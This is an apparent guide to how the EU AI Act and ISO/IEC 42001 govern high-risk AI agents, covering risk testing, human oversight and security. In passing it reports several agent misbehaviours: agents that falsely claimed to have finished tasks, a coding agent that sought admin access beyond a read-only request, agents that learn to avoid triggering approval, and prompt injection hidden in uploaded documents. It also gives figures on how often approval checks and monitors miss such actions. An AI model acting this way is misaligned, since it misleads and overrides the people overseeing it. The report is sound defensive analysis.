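A small provider should therefore think carefully before paying for ISO/IEC 42001 certification as a step towards complying with the Act. Certification could require more paperwork than the simplified quality system, and it would not close the Article 17 gaps. If customers do not ask for a certificate, the company may do better to spend the money on testing the agent.

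### What a certificate is good for

A provider of high-risk agents benefits mainly from the work done to earn the certificate. The company will already have named responsible people, documented its development process and practised internal audits. It can compare these procedures with EN 18286 and add what is missing instead of building a second system. If an authority later investigates, the records may help show that the company took care, but they cannot excuse an agent that breaks the rules.

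The standard may be more useful to deployers than to providers, because Article 17 does not require deployers to build a quality management system. The bank can use ISO/IEC 42001 to organise its oversight, monitoring and log-keeping for the loan agent and to check that staff carry them out. The accounts department can use the same procedures for the invoice agent, for which the Act requires very little.

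A certificate gives buyers some evidence about a supplier. From December 2027, a bank that buys a new loan agent should first ask for the EU declaration of conformity and the instructions for use, since these concern the agent itself. A certificate with the right scope adds some assurance that the supplier has a working routine for handling faults that appear after the sale.

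## How are an agent's risks assessed and tested?

The EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk agent to identify the risks the agent poses to people, reduce them as far as technically feasible and test the agent before release. ISO/IEC 42001 requires a similar assessment for any agent within the scope of a company's management system. Both assessments depend on knowing what the system does, which takes more work to find out when the system chooses its own steps.

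### Article 9 step by step

The European Commission's *Article 9* requires risk management to continue throughout the system's life. The software company that sells the loan agent would start by identifying the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when the bank uses the agent as intended. For example, the agent might misread a payslip and recommend rejecting someone who can afford the loan.

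The company then estimates and evaluates the risks under intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. Misuse need not be malicious. For example, a loan officer might accept every recommendation without reading it, or use the agent for business loans it was never tested on. After release, the company also has to evaluate any further risks it finds in its monitoring data.

The company must first eliminate or reduce each risk through design as far as technically feasible, then add controls where it cannot eliminate the risk, and then give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. If the agent could email a rejection by mistake, the company should consider removing its ability to send rejections before relying on a warning in the manual.

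The company must then judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, both for each hazard and for the agent as a whole. The overall judgement matters for agents because many small, individually acceptable risks can add up to an unacceptable one.

Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. A provider would have a weak case for excluding errors in a credit-history service run by someone else, because the provider decides whether the agent may call that service and what the agent does with a doubtful answer.

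Testing must show that the agent performs consistently for its intended purpose and meets the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems. It must happen before release, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". The company might decide that the agent may give a wrong recommendation in at most one application in 100. Setting metrics and thresholds in advance stops the company from choosing whichever ones make the agent look best. Providers may also test under real-world conditions before release. In July 2026, the European Union extended this option from Annex III systems to many regulated products.

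### Risk and impact under ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001 divides the same work into risk assessment (clause 6.1.2), risk treatment (6.1.3) and impact assessment (6.1.4). The company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, but its risk assessment method must produce consistent and comparable results. Two people who assess the invoice agent should therefore reach similar conclusions.

The impact assessment must cover foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. The controls in A.5 require the company to set up a process for the assessment, keep the results, and examine effects on individuals and society.

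The EU AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm. Nannini and colleagues trace the definition in ISO/IEC 42001 to ISO's general vocabulary, in which risk is the effect of uncertainty on objectives. The standard still requires a company to consider harm to outsiders, but a provider that wants one procedure for both texts should use the Act's definition and add risks to its own business separately.

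### Listing what an agent can do

If a program only scores loan applications, its provider can start the risk assessment from that single output. An agent can send messages, change records and look things up in an order nobody planned, so Nannini and colleagues argue that its provider should begin with a complete inventory of what the agent can do to the outside world, which data and systems it uses, and whose rights it could affect. They use the inventory mainly to find out which laws apply. It is just as necessary for the risk assessment under Article 9, since a company cannot assess the risk of a misdirected email without knowing that the agent can send email.

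Part of the loan agent's inventory might look like this:

| Possible action | Data | Connected system | People affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read an application and its attachments | Income, debts, sometimes health or family details | Document store | Applicant, partner, children |
| Look up a credit history | Identity, past loans, missed payments | Data company's service | Applicant, anyone the service confuses with the applicant |
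| Ask for a missing document | Contact details, reason for the request | Bank's email | Applicant, anyone who shares the mailbox |
| Recommend approval or rejection | All of the above | Lending system | Applicant, loan officer |

The last column includes people who never applied for a loan. Someone who began the assessment with the agent's purpose, which is to help assess applicants, could easily miss them.

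The inventory should cover everything the agent can do, including what nobody expects it to do. If the email connection also lets the agent delete messages, deletion belongs on the list until the company removes that permission. It helps to note which actions the bank can reverse. A loan officer can correct a wrong recommendation in the lending system, but cannot recall an email the applicant has read.

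### Harmless tools in combination

Some risks appear only when an agent uses several tools together. Suppose an applicant attaches a hospital letter to explain a gap in her income. One tool extracts text from attachments, and another scores whatever text it receives. Each works correctly, but together they can lower the applicant's score because of her illness. A company that assessed the tools one at a time would probably miss this risk.

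Testing every sequence of tool calls is impossible for most agents. Nannini and colleagues point out that k tools used over n steps give up to kⁿ sequences. Ten tools and six steps give up to a million, before counting the different documents the agent might read. Even without the many pointless sequences, there would be far too many to test.

A company can instead look for dangerous combinations of properties. In February 2026 the Spanish data protection authority adopted a heuristic called the "rule of 2", under which an agent should not do all three of these things without human oversight: process untrusted input, access sensitive data and take autonomous action affecting individuals. The loan agent could do all three, because it reads documents from strangers, sees credit histories and writes to applicants.

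The heuristic comes from work on prompt injection, so it is good for finding agents that an attacker could turn against their users. It would flag the loan agent but miss the problem with the hospital letter. To find that problem, the company has to trace each kind of sensitive data through the inventory and check which later actions could use it.

### How small errors add up

Long tasks create another risk that tests of single steps do not show. If an agent completes each step correctly with probability p, it completes all n steps of a task correctly with probability pⁿ. At 99% reliability per step, an agent completes all 40 steps of a 40-step task correctly about 67% of the time (0.99⁴⁰).

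| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 40 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 13% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 67% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 96% | 90% |

To complete 95% of 40-step tasks without error, the agent would need about 99.87% reliability per step.

This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that nobody corrects them. Agents often correct errors, since they read the result of each action and can try again. Suppose a check after each step catches 80% of errors and the agent then fixes them. The rate of uncorrected errors falls from 1% to 0.2% per step, and the chance of completing all 40 steps correctly rises to about 92%. The check has to come before any action the bank cannot reverse. It helps less if it uses the same model as the agent, because it then tends to miss the same errors.

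An agent's errors are often not independent. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on agent failures, notes that errors compound over a sequence of steps and can lead the agent away from its goal. An agent that misreads an applicant's salary at step 3 may use the wrong figure in every later calculation.

Errors can also be concentrated in one group of people. Suppose the loan agent makes no errors on 90% of applications, but gets 10% of steps wrong on the other 10%, which come from people with foreign payslips. Its average reliability is still 99% per step. About 90% of applications contain no errors, which looks better than 67%, but nearly 99% of those with foreign payslips contain at least one. The provider therefore needs results for each affected group as well as an average, since Article 9 covers risks to fundamental rights, including non-discrimination.

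### What agent trials can show

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 15*). It sets no minimum figure but asks the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks. The appropriate level depends on the system's intended purpose and the state of the art (*Recital 74*, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). The provider must declare the accuracy level and metrics in the instructions for use (*Article 15*, summarised by the European Commission).

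An experiment at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, shows why the choice of metric matters. Gardhouse and colleagues describe how the company had Claude run an office vending machine for about a month in 2025. The agent had to find products, set prices, manage stock and make a profit. It handled several of these tasks well, such as finding suppliers of specialty drinks that staff wanted. But it sold metal cubes below cost, gave large discounts to employees who asked, and ended the month with a loss. A test of whether it could find a supplier or adjust its stock would not have revealed these problems.

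Anthropic repeated the experiment months later with better models, better oversight tools and a second agent acting as chief executive. Results improved substantially in its own offices, but at the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal* the same system lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. The difference suggests a problem for testing under Article 9. If the software company tests the loan agent only with its own staff posing as applicants, it may learn little about how the agent treats the bank's customers.

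A red-teaming study by Shapira and colleagues, cited by Nannini and colleagues, tested deployed agents that had email, persistent memory and command-line access. Some agents reported that they had completed a task when the state of the system showed that they had not. An accuracy test should therefore check the lending system itself rather than rely on the agent's report.

These trials can help a provider identify risks and design tests, but they cannot show that a particular agent meets a threshold. They involve too few comparable runs to estimate a failure rate, and the vending machine trials used models from 2025. The provider needs to run its own agent many times on tasks like those the agent will perform.

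The company can use the same arithmetic as for repeated steps to work out how many test runs it needs. Suppose the threshold is one wrong recommendation in 100. An agent with a 1% error rate would get all 300 of 300 independent test applications right only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so a perfect result is fairly good evidence that an agent meets the threshold. With only 30 applications, the same agent would get them all right 74% of the time, so a perfect result is weak evidence. The company should also run some applications several times, because an agent may choose different tools and reach a different answer on the same input.

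Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act's performance measures of accuracy, consistency and robustness do not suit agents, although robustness comes closest. Their criticism is convincing if a provider reports one accuracy score for single answers. But Article 9 lets the provider choose metrics that fit the agent's purpose, such as the share of whole applications handled correctly, the result for the worst-affected group or the number of unauthorised actions. The provider should also declare these figures to the bank. Recital 74 urges providers to avoid misleading statements, and "99% accurate" would be misleading if it described single answers from an agent that gets one application in three wrong.

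The greater difficulty is that good tests are scarce. Syed and colleagues describe a "capability-trust gap" in which popular benchmarks measure whether agents can fix software or navigate websites, but do not by themselves measure whether agents resist attack or keep to their goal over a long task. Nannini and colleagues add that evaluations often use a language model with known biases as the judge, and that results for multi-agent systems are hard to reproduce. They also cite the 2025 AI Agent Index, which covered 30 deployed products and found that fewer than 10% of agent developers reported external safety evaluations. A provider that buys an agent as a component will usually have to do its own testing.

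### Data the agent collects while running

Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to manage the data sets they use for training, validation and testing. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. Providers must also examine it for bias. If a system does not involve training a model, these rules apply only to the test data.

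An agent also collects data while it works, such as applicants' documents, search results and notes in its memory. Article 10 does not directly cover most of this data, because the Act defines training data as data used to fit a system's learnable parameters and treats what a running system receives or acquires as input data. If the software company later uses the bank's old applications to train the agent further, those applications become training data and Article 10 applies.

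An agent's memory is harder to classify. Suppose the agent stores past recommendations and consults them when a similar application arrives. The model's parameters do not change, so the stored recommendations are probably input data. Yet an unfair rejection in March can influence another in June, much as biased training data would. Article 10 requires providers to look for bias, especially where outputs influence future inputs, but only in their data sets. The provider should treat the memory as a risk under Article 9 and test the agent with both a full memory and an empty one.

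The data controls in ISO/IEC 42001 fit this material better. They include A.7.4, on the quality of operating data, and A.7.5, which requires a process for recording where data came from. With such a record, the company could find and remove every stored note that came from a faulty credit report. Nannini and colleagues also advise providers to decide in advance when operational logs become training data.

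Testing for bias may require sensitive data, such as applicants' ethnic origin or health. A new Article 4a, which replaced Article 10(5) in July 2026, allows providers of high-risk systems to process such data if strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must show that other data, including synthetic data, would not work. They must also restrict access, keep the data from other parties and delete it once they have corrected the bias. The article also extends this permission to deployers and to providers of other AI systems, but does not oblige them to look for bias.

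### Who must assess the impact on fundamental rights?

Article 9's duty falls on the provider, who may never meet the people an agent affects. Article 27 also requires certain deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27 Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment for High-Risk AI Systems*, this duty applies to public bodies, private entities that provide public services, and any deployer that uses AI to assess consumers' creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance.

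The European Commission's *Recital 96* gives education, healthcare, social services, housing and the administration of justice as examples of areas where private companies may provide public services. The European Commission's *Article 27* excludes systems intended for critical infrastructure. The duty also doesn't cover high-risk systems in regulated products unless they also have an Annex III use.

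| Deployer and use | Assessment required? |
|---|---|
| Bank that assesses consumers' loan applications | Yes |
| Public hospital that uses an agent to rank job applicants | Yes |
| Private retailer that uses the same agent to rank job applicants | No |
| Public electricity company that uses a high-risk agent to run the grid | No |
| Any business that uses the invoice agent | No |

The bank has to describe how it will use the loan agent and how often, who is likely to be affected, and what harm they could suffer. It must also describe its human oversight and what it will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. It then notifies the market surveillance authority of the results. In similar cases, it may rely on an earlier assessment, including one by the provider. Since the July 2026 amendment, it may also refer to relevant parts of its data protection impact assessment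 instead of repeating them. The AI Office has to prepare a questionnaire to make the process easier.

The duty begins on 2 December 2027 with the other rules for Annex III systems. *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), by the Spanish consumer organisation CECU, criticises the duty's limited scope and minimal procedural safeguards. The objection to the scope is strong for recruitment. A large retailer may reject far more applicants than a small public hospital, but only the hospital has to assess the effect on applicants' rights. The retailer's applicants still benefit from the provider's risk management under Article 9, but the provider may not know how the retailer recruits. If the retailer adopts ISO/IEC 42001, clause 6.1.4 requires it to carry out an impact assessment, though it does not have to send the results to an authority.

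### When one agent delegates to another

ISO/IEC 42005, published in May 2025, gives guidance on carrying out an AI impact assessment. An organisation following it identifies the people a system affects directly and indirectly. Nannini and colleagues find that the guidance works well for one agent but not when an agent delegates to others, because the standard has no method for combining the assessments of the different agents.

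Suppose the loan agent asks a specialist's agent to confirm an applicant's salary. The specialist's agent emails the employer, who learns that the applicant wants to borrow money. The software company's assessment covers applicants and loan officers, but not employers, because its own agent never contacts them. The specialist assessed its agent for routine salary checks and may not have considered what an employer could infer from a lender's request. Each assessment may be reasonable, but neither covers this harm.

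The software company could ask the specialist for its action inventory and add it to its own. If the specialist's agent delegates further, the company would also need the inventory of every agent down the chain. The combined inventory would reveal the email to the employer, but compiling it depends on every supplier's cooperation. It would also miss harms that arise only from how the agents interact, such as when two agents each treat the other's guess as confirmation.

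The method cannot work if the loan agent chooses other agents while it is running, because nobody can inspect the inventory of an agent that has not been chosen yet. Article 9 also does not explain how to assess a chain of agents from several providers, but the provider must still judge the overall risk of its own system acceptable. Until there is a way to assess such chains, the software company can defend that judgement more easily if it lets the loan agent delegate only to agents on a fixed list and tests them together.

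## What does human oversight of an agent require?

A high-risk agent needs a person who can follow what it is doing, disagree with it and stop it. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to design the agent to allow this, and Article 26(2) requires the deployer to assign suitable people to the task. Neither article requires a person to approve every step. Both will apply to the loan agent from 2 December 2027. The invoice agent is not high-risk, so the accounts department can decide how closely to supervise it.

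### Article 14(4) in the middle of a task

The European Commission's *Article 14* lists five things that people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". For a program that only scores loan applications, all five concern a single output. An agent, however, may be at step 12 of 40 when someone checks it, and may have already completed some actions.

Under point (a), overseers must understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor it well enough to notice anomalies. A loan officer who sees only the final recommendation cannot do this. If the agent has opened another applicant's file or queried the credit-history service eleven times about the same person, the officer needs to know while the agent is still working. The provider therefore has to display the plan, the actions so far and the next action in terms the officer understands.

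Point (b) concerns automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. With an agent, this bias can build up during the task, because an officer checking step 12 may assume the first eleven steps were right. Overseers need only be able to "remain aware" of the tendency, so a warning on the screen might satisfy the wording. A better design would have the officer read the payslip before seeing the agent's figure for the applicant's salary.

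Point (c) requires that overseers can interpret the output correctly. An agent can usually write a fluent explanation of why it recommends a rejection, but one of the common failures that Syed and colleagues list is an explanation that does not reflect how the system reached its result. The officer should be able to open the payslip and credit report that the agent used, instead of having to rely on its description of them.

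Under point (d), a person must be able to disregard, override or reverse the output. Correcting an agent's mistake in mid-task is harder than disregarding a recommendation, because the agent may already have used a wrong figure, such as a salary, in several later steps that must then be repeated.

Point (e) requires a stop button or similar procedure that brings the system to a halt "in a safe state". Cutting the power does not always do this. For example, if an agent stops after recording a loan as approved but before attaching the conditions, an employee may pay out the loan without them. The provider has to decide where the agent can stop safely, what happens to half-finished actions, and how to stop any sub-agents that are still running.

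### What the provider builds and the bank staffs

Article 14(3) allows two kinds of oversight measure, which can be used alone or together. The provider builds the first kind into the system, where technically feasible, and identifies the second kind for the deployer to carry out. In either case, the provider must do this before release. For the loan agent, the software company would build the display, the approval step and the stop button. It might also specify that a qualified loan officer must decide every rejection, which only the bank can arrange.

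The bank must then assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Competence includes understanding both lending and the agent's typical mistakes. An officer has authority only if they can stop the agent without first asking the manager whose targets depend on it. Support includes enough time, so a bank that gives one officer 900 recommendations a day to review has probably not met the duty, even if the officer is well trained.

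Article 26(3), as reproduced by the European Commission, leaves the bank free to organise its own staff and resources when it implements the provider's oversight measures. It can use one oversight team or spread the work across its branches, but it needs evidence that the arrangement works. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, observes that companies often assume an organisational chart is enough. A chart shows who is responsible, but not whether that person has the training or the time.

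### Why an instruction to the agent is not enough

If a provider wrote "never send a rejection without approval" into the agent's instructions, the agent would probably follow the rule most of the time. But the model also has to interpret the rule, and it might treat an officer's "please finish this one today" as approval. A sentence hidden in an applicant's attachment could also lead it to act as if the rule did not apply.

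Recital 73 of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) describes a stronger measure, built-in operational constraints that the system cannot override. An instruction to the agent does not qualify, but an approval step does if the software that sends the bank's email blocks a rejection until an officer confirms it through a channel the agent cannot use. Limits on the agent's permissions also qualify.

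Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives an example from the company's own use of Claude Code, its agent for writing and running software. An employee asked for read-only access to billing data, and the agent tried to assign a role with full administrative control. A separate automatic check blocked the action. The request was clear, but it could not by itself prevent the agent from doing more.

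Nannini and colleagues give another reason not to depend on the agent's cooperation. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding results, may teach an agent to evade oversight. For example, an agent rewarded only for finishing tasks could learn to avoid actions that trigger an approval request.

### Competence, literacy and the ISO controls

The AI literacy duty in Article 4 already applies to the accounts department. It covers staff and others who operate AI on the company's behalf, such as contractors. The company's literacy measures must take account of what these people know, where they will use the system and whom it will affect. A clerk who supervises the invoice agent should therefore learn how it handles a changed bank account, not just how chatbots work in general.

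The European Union softened this duty in July 2026 because it considered the stricter version unsuitable for some companies and a burden, especially on smaller ones. The Commission must now publish practical examples of how to comply. But the amendment did not soften Article 26(2), so the bank still may not assign oversight of the loan agent to someone without the necessary competence.

For the invoice agent, ISO/IEC 42001 requires more than the Act, because its competence requirement covers the clerk, while Article 4 only requires the company to support the clerk's learning. Among the standard's controls on the use of AI systems, A.9.2 requires the company to define and document its processes for responsible use. AvISO's *Processes for responsible use of AI systems* suggests considering required approvals and the cost of ongoing monitoring. AvISO's *Intended use of the AI system*, which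 gives guidance on A.9.4, mentions the resources needed to apply human oversight "as required".

None of this specifies which of an agent's actions need human involvement. IAPP's *ISO standard offers AI Management System template* fairly describes ISO/IEC 42001 as light on detail.

Standards bodies are drafting more specific standards. ISO/IEC (2025) released a draft of ISO/IEC 42105, on human oversight of AI systems, for comment until February 2026. It contains guidance for all types of organisation, so it could help both the bank and the accounts department. For Article 14, the European standards bodies are preparing prEN 18229-3, which BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) lists as a draft issued on 30 July. Nannini and colleagues had described human oversight as part of prEN 18229-1, but it now has its own document. The new draft contains requirements as well as guidance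 and is mainly for providers, according to CEN/CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework*. Until it is final, providers can consult the *Human oversight guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, which explains Article 14 in its original wording, which is still current.

### Approval, live supervision and later review

A person can approve an action before it happens, watch the agent and interrupt it, or review its work afterwards.

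| Form of oversight | Where it works best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before an action | Payments, sent messages, permanent deletions | The agent has to wait, and reviewers stop reading the requests |
| Live supervision | Long tasks with steps slow enough for a person to follow | The person may notice a mistake only after the agent has made it |
| Later review | Reversible actions, and patterns across many cases | Too late for anything the company cannot undo |

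Later review can reveal problems that the other two miss. If the loan agent asks applicants with foreign names for extra documents, each request may look reasonable to the officer who approves it. The pattern becomes visible only when someone compares several hundred applications.

The case for prior approval of irreversible actions follows from Article 14(4)(d), under which a person must be able to override or reverse the output where appropriate. An action that cannot be reversed can only be overridden before it happens. A stop button does not help much, because an agent can send an email faster than a person can read it. A payment to the wrong account may be recoverable, but the company then depends on the recipient or the bank to return it.

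The EU AI Act does not require human approval of every step. Article 14(1) requires only that people can effectively oversee the system while it is in use, and oversight must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". Under Article 14(5), if a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, at least two people must separately confirm the match before the deployer acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses. The Act does not expressly require such confirmation for high-risk systems in general.

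Other laws may require more oversight. Nannini and colleagues note that recruitment agents can trigger Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. A bank that lets an agent reject applicants on its own would also have to check that article.

A provider can comply with Article 14 of the EU AI Act by concentrating human attention on a few consequential actions, though the article gives almost no help in choosing them. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act's approach to oversight is poorly suited to systems designed to work largely without people. This is a strong objection to any design that depends on a person following each step, but Article 14 does not prescribe such a design.

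### Setting the automation boundary

The company itself has to decide what an agent may do autonomously. Syed and colleagues propose four risk tiers, ranging from easily verified work, such as information retrieval, to uses where failure causes irreversible harm, such as healthcare. The tiers help a company decide how much oversight an agent needs overall. But one agent may take both trivial and serious actions within a minute, so the company also has to classify individual actions.

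Reversibility is a good starting point, but is not enough by itself. A polite request for a missing payslip is irreversible and almost harmless. A recommendation to reject an applicant is reversible until the officer acts on it, but it can cost someone a home. The company should therefore also consider the effect on people and how uncertain the agent's information is. For the loan agent, the result might look like this:

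| Action | Can the bank undo it? | Effect on people | Uncertainty | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort an applicant's documents | Yes | Small | Low | Agent acts alone |
| Ask for a missing payslip, using a fixed text | No | Small | Low | Agent acts alone |
| Ask about a gap in income that may be due to illness | No | Potentially serious | High | Officer approves first |
| Delete a file that looks like a duplicate | Only with a backup | Serious if the file was unique | Medium | Alone if a backup exists, otherwise approval |
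| Send a rejection | No | Serious | Varies | Officer decides |

Uncertainty is the hardest of the three to measure. The agent's own statement of confidence is weak evidence, so the company should rely where possible on signs that ordinary software can check, such as conflicting salaries in two documents or a supplier's bank account that differs from the one on file.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a version of Claude Code that may read files freely and edit files within its project, since the user can review and undo those edits. An automatic check examines most other actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous.

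Limits on single actions may not limit their combined effect. If the invoice agent may pay up to €5,000 without approval, it could mistakenly pay ten instalments of €4,900 to the same supplier in an afternoon. A daily limit for each supplier would catch this. The approval request should also contain the exact recipient, amount and account number, since a manager who approves "pay the March invoices" has not checked these details.

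### How much can one person review?

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a day and a person needs 30 seconds to check each one. Checking them all would take eight hours and twenty minutes, which is more than a normal working day. If only 2% of the actions need approval, the person can check those 20 in ten minutes. Spending five minutes on each would give the person time to open the underlying documents, and would still take only an hour and forty minutes.

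Whether 2% is realistic depends on the agent's work. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) examined nearly a million tool calls by agents built on Anthropic's models and found that only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Almost half of the calls came from software engineering, where undoing a change is often easy. An invoice agent that makes 200 payments among its 1,000 daily actions would require 100 minutes of approvals a day, at 30 seconds each. The accounts department could reduce this by requiring approval only for large payments and new bank accounts, but it would then accept the risk of small mistaken payments.

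### How people supervise agents in practice

The same Anthropic study, published in February 2026, also measured how people supervise Claude Code. Among users with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran with every action approved automatically. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

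Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, from approving each action to watching and stepping in when necessary. This is plausible, but users' reasons for interrupting only partly support it. They most often interrupted to provide missing technical context or corrections (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). An interruption shows that the user was paying attention, but not that they would have noticed a dangerous action.

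Agents can also ask for help themselves. In a study by Anthropic, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. Anthropic warns that Claude Code may not be stopping at the right moments. The study covers only Anthropic's models, and Claude itself classified much of the data.

An experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026 tested approval more directly. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) blocked it. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

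Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. Combining the check with the testers would have helped very little, because the testers caught only six of the 116 commands it missed.

The testers worked in an artificial environment and not on their own projects, so they had less to lose from a mistake and may have been less careful than people protecting their own company's data. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, since it was making the automatic check the default in its product. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that constant confirmation requests do not produce safe behaviour, but notes that the check still missed 11% of the commands. He also wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claim that the check stops prompt injection.

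Data from ordinary use are consistent with the experiment. Users approved 97% of requests to take a single action but rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented. These figures do not measure attention alone, because most single requests were probably harmless and people may reject a plan because they prefer another approach. They still suggest that people engage more with a whole plan than with repeated small requests. A loan officer could approve the agent's plan for an unusual application and then receive a new request only if the agent departs from the plan or reaches an irreversible step.

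The bank can check whether its officers behave like the testers by running the same kind of test. It can occasionally insert a recommendation with a known error, without letting it affect a real applicant, and measure how many officers notice. If few do, the bank needs to change the number or design of the requests, because another warning about automation bias is unlikely to be enough.

### When the selection rule misses a harmful action

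Selecting only a few actions for approval saves time, but nobody sees the other actions before they take effect. Even a skilled reviewer can't stop a harmful action that the selection rule misses. If the rule selects a share *s* of harmful actions and the reviewer stops a share *r* of those, the share of all harmful actions stopped is *s* × *r*.

Anthropic's engineers tested their automatic check on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user authorised, and it missed 17% of them. The check is designed to block actions itself, but a company could use a similar one to select actions for a person to review. The table combines the 17% miss rate with the result for human reviewers in the August experiment. The 90% figure for an attentive reviewer is an assumption.

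| Arrangement | Selected (*s*) | Stopped by reviewer (*r*) | Harmful actions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything, inattentive reviewer | 100% | 13.6% | 14% |
| Approve selected actions, inattentive reviewer | 83% | 13.6% | 11% |
| Approve selected actions, attentive reviewer | 83% | 90% | 75% |

The figures come from different tests of coding agents and cannot be used to predict how a loan agent would perform. They do show that a shorter queue improves safety only if reviewers use the extra time to look more carefully, and even then a quarter of the harmful actions in this example go through.

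Random checks of the unselected actions can show a company what its rule misses, but only slowly. Suppose the rule misses two harmful actions a day among 980, and someone checks ten at random. The chance of finding at least one is about 2% a day, or roughly one in three over 20 working days. Complaints, returned payments and corrected records will usually reveal a weak rule sooner. None of these methods can recover an email the agent has already sent, so the company should also prevent the agent from taking the most serious actions at all.

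### Who takes the blame?

The legal scholar Melanie Fink objects that a human overseer may take the blame for failures they could not prevent. The August experiment shows how this could happen. If an officer approves a harmful action after 50 harmless ones, the record contains a human approval, and the bank can describe the failure as the officer's mistake, even though most people in that position would probably have made the same one.

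The provider's design duties apply regardless of what the officer does. Article 14(1) requires a system that people can effectively oversee, and an interface that produces hundreds of near-identical requests may fail that test even if somebody answers every one. Article 14(2) describes oversight as a protection especially against risks that remain after the provider has met the other requirements, so the provider cannot excuse an inaccurate or insecure agent by pointing to the person who supervised it. The bank has a separate duty to give that person authority and support.

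This answers the objection under regulatory law, but it does not protect the officer from being disciplined at work. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, favours Ben Green's proposal to move from individual to institutional oversight. An institution would have to justify and evaluate its use of an AI system, and the decision would go through democratic review. This suits a public authority better than a private bank, but a bank could adopt part of it by having management approve the automation boundary, the number of requests per officer and the results of the tests with planted errors. If an officer then misses a harmful action, the bank can examine whether those decisions gave them a realistic chance of catching it.

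## How must an agent's access to tools and data be secured?

An agent should have only the access its task requires, and software outside the model should enforce the limits. This is the most dependable method because nobody can guarantee that a language model will ignore malicious instructions in its input. Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to withstand attacks but does not prescribe this method.

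### What Article 15(5) requires

Under Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act, a high-risk system must be resilient against attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, providers must also address weaknesses specific to AI, including tampering with training data or pre-trained components, inputs designed to make a model make mistakes, attacks on confidentiality, and model flaws.

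The list does not mention prompt injection, but the general duty covers it. An applicant who hides text in a payslip to get a favourable recommendation is trying to alter the loan agent's output. The bank allows applicants to upload documents, but not to direct the agent. The hidden text is also an input designed to cause the model to make a mistake.

Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act covers robustness against errors and faults, and feedback loops in systems that continue to learn. Article 15(5) covers cybersecurity, though some papers, including the analysis by Nannini and colleagues, cite Article 15(4) for it. If the loan agent confuses two applicants with the same name, the problem falls under Article 15(4). If someone planted a false record to cause the confusion, Article 15(5) applies as well. Checking dates of birth may help in both cases, but the provider has to test the agent against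 attacks as well as accidents.

Nannini and colleagues expect the unfinished cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, to address the threats that arise when agents call tools and to cover where in a system to enforce limits on access. However, they found that recent classifications of attacks on agents appeared too late to be included in the January 2026 drafts. A provider should therefore consult current security research as well as the draft.

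### Why text can misdirect an agent

A language model receives instructions and data together as text, whereas a conventional program keeps them separate. The provider's rules, the user's request and a stranger's email may therefore all sit in the same context. According to Syed and colleagues, current models do not reliably separate trusted instructions from untrusted text. This is a particular problem for agents because they routinely read emails, web pages and database records.

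*Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), guidance from the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), distinguishes direct from indirect prompt injection. In a direct attack, someone, possibly a legitimate user, enters misleading text into the agent. In an indirect attack, the text is in a document, website or message that the agent consults. People may be unable to see the text, and the attack can work without anyone clicking on anything. If the agent saves the text to its memory, the text can also affect later tasks, when its origin is no longer apparent.

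Syed and colleagues report a benchmark by Zhan and colleagues that tested 30 tool-using agents on 1,054 cases of indirect injection. An agent built on GPT-4 followed the injected instruction in about a quarter of cases, and more often when the attackers reinforced it. The result shows that the weakness was common when GPT-4 came out in 2023, but it doesn't measure how often current agents fail. A provider needs to measure that rate on its own agent, with the model and tools its customers will use.

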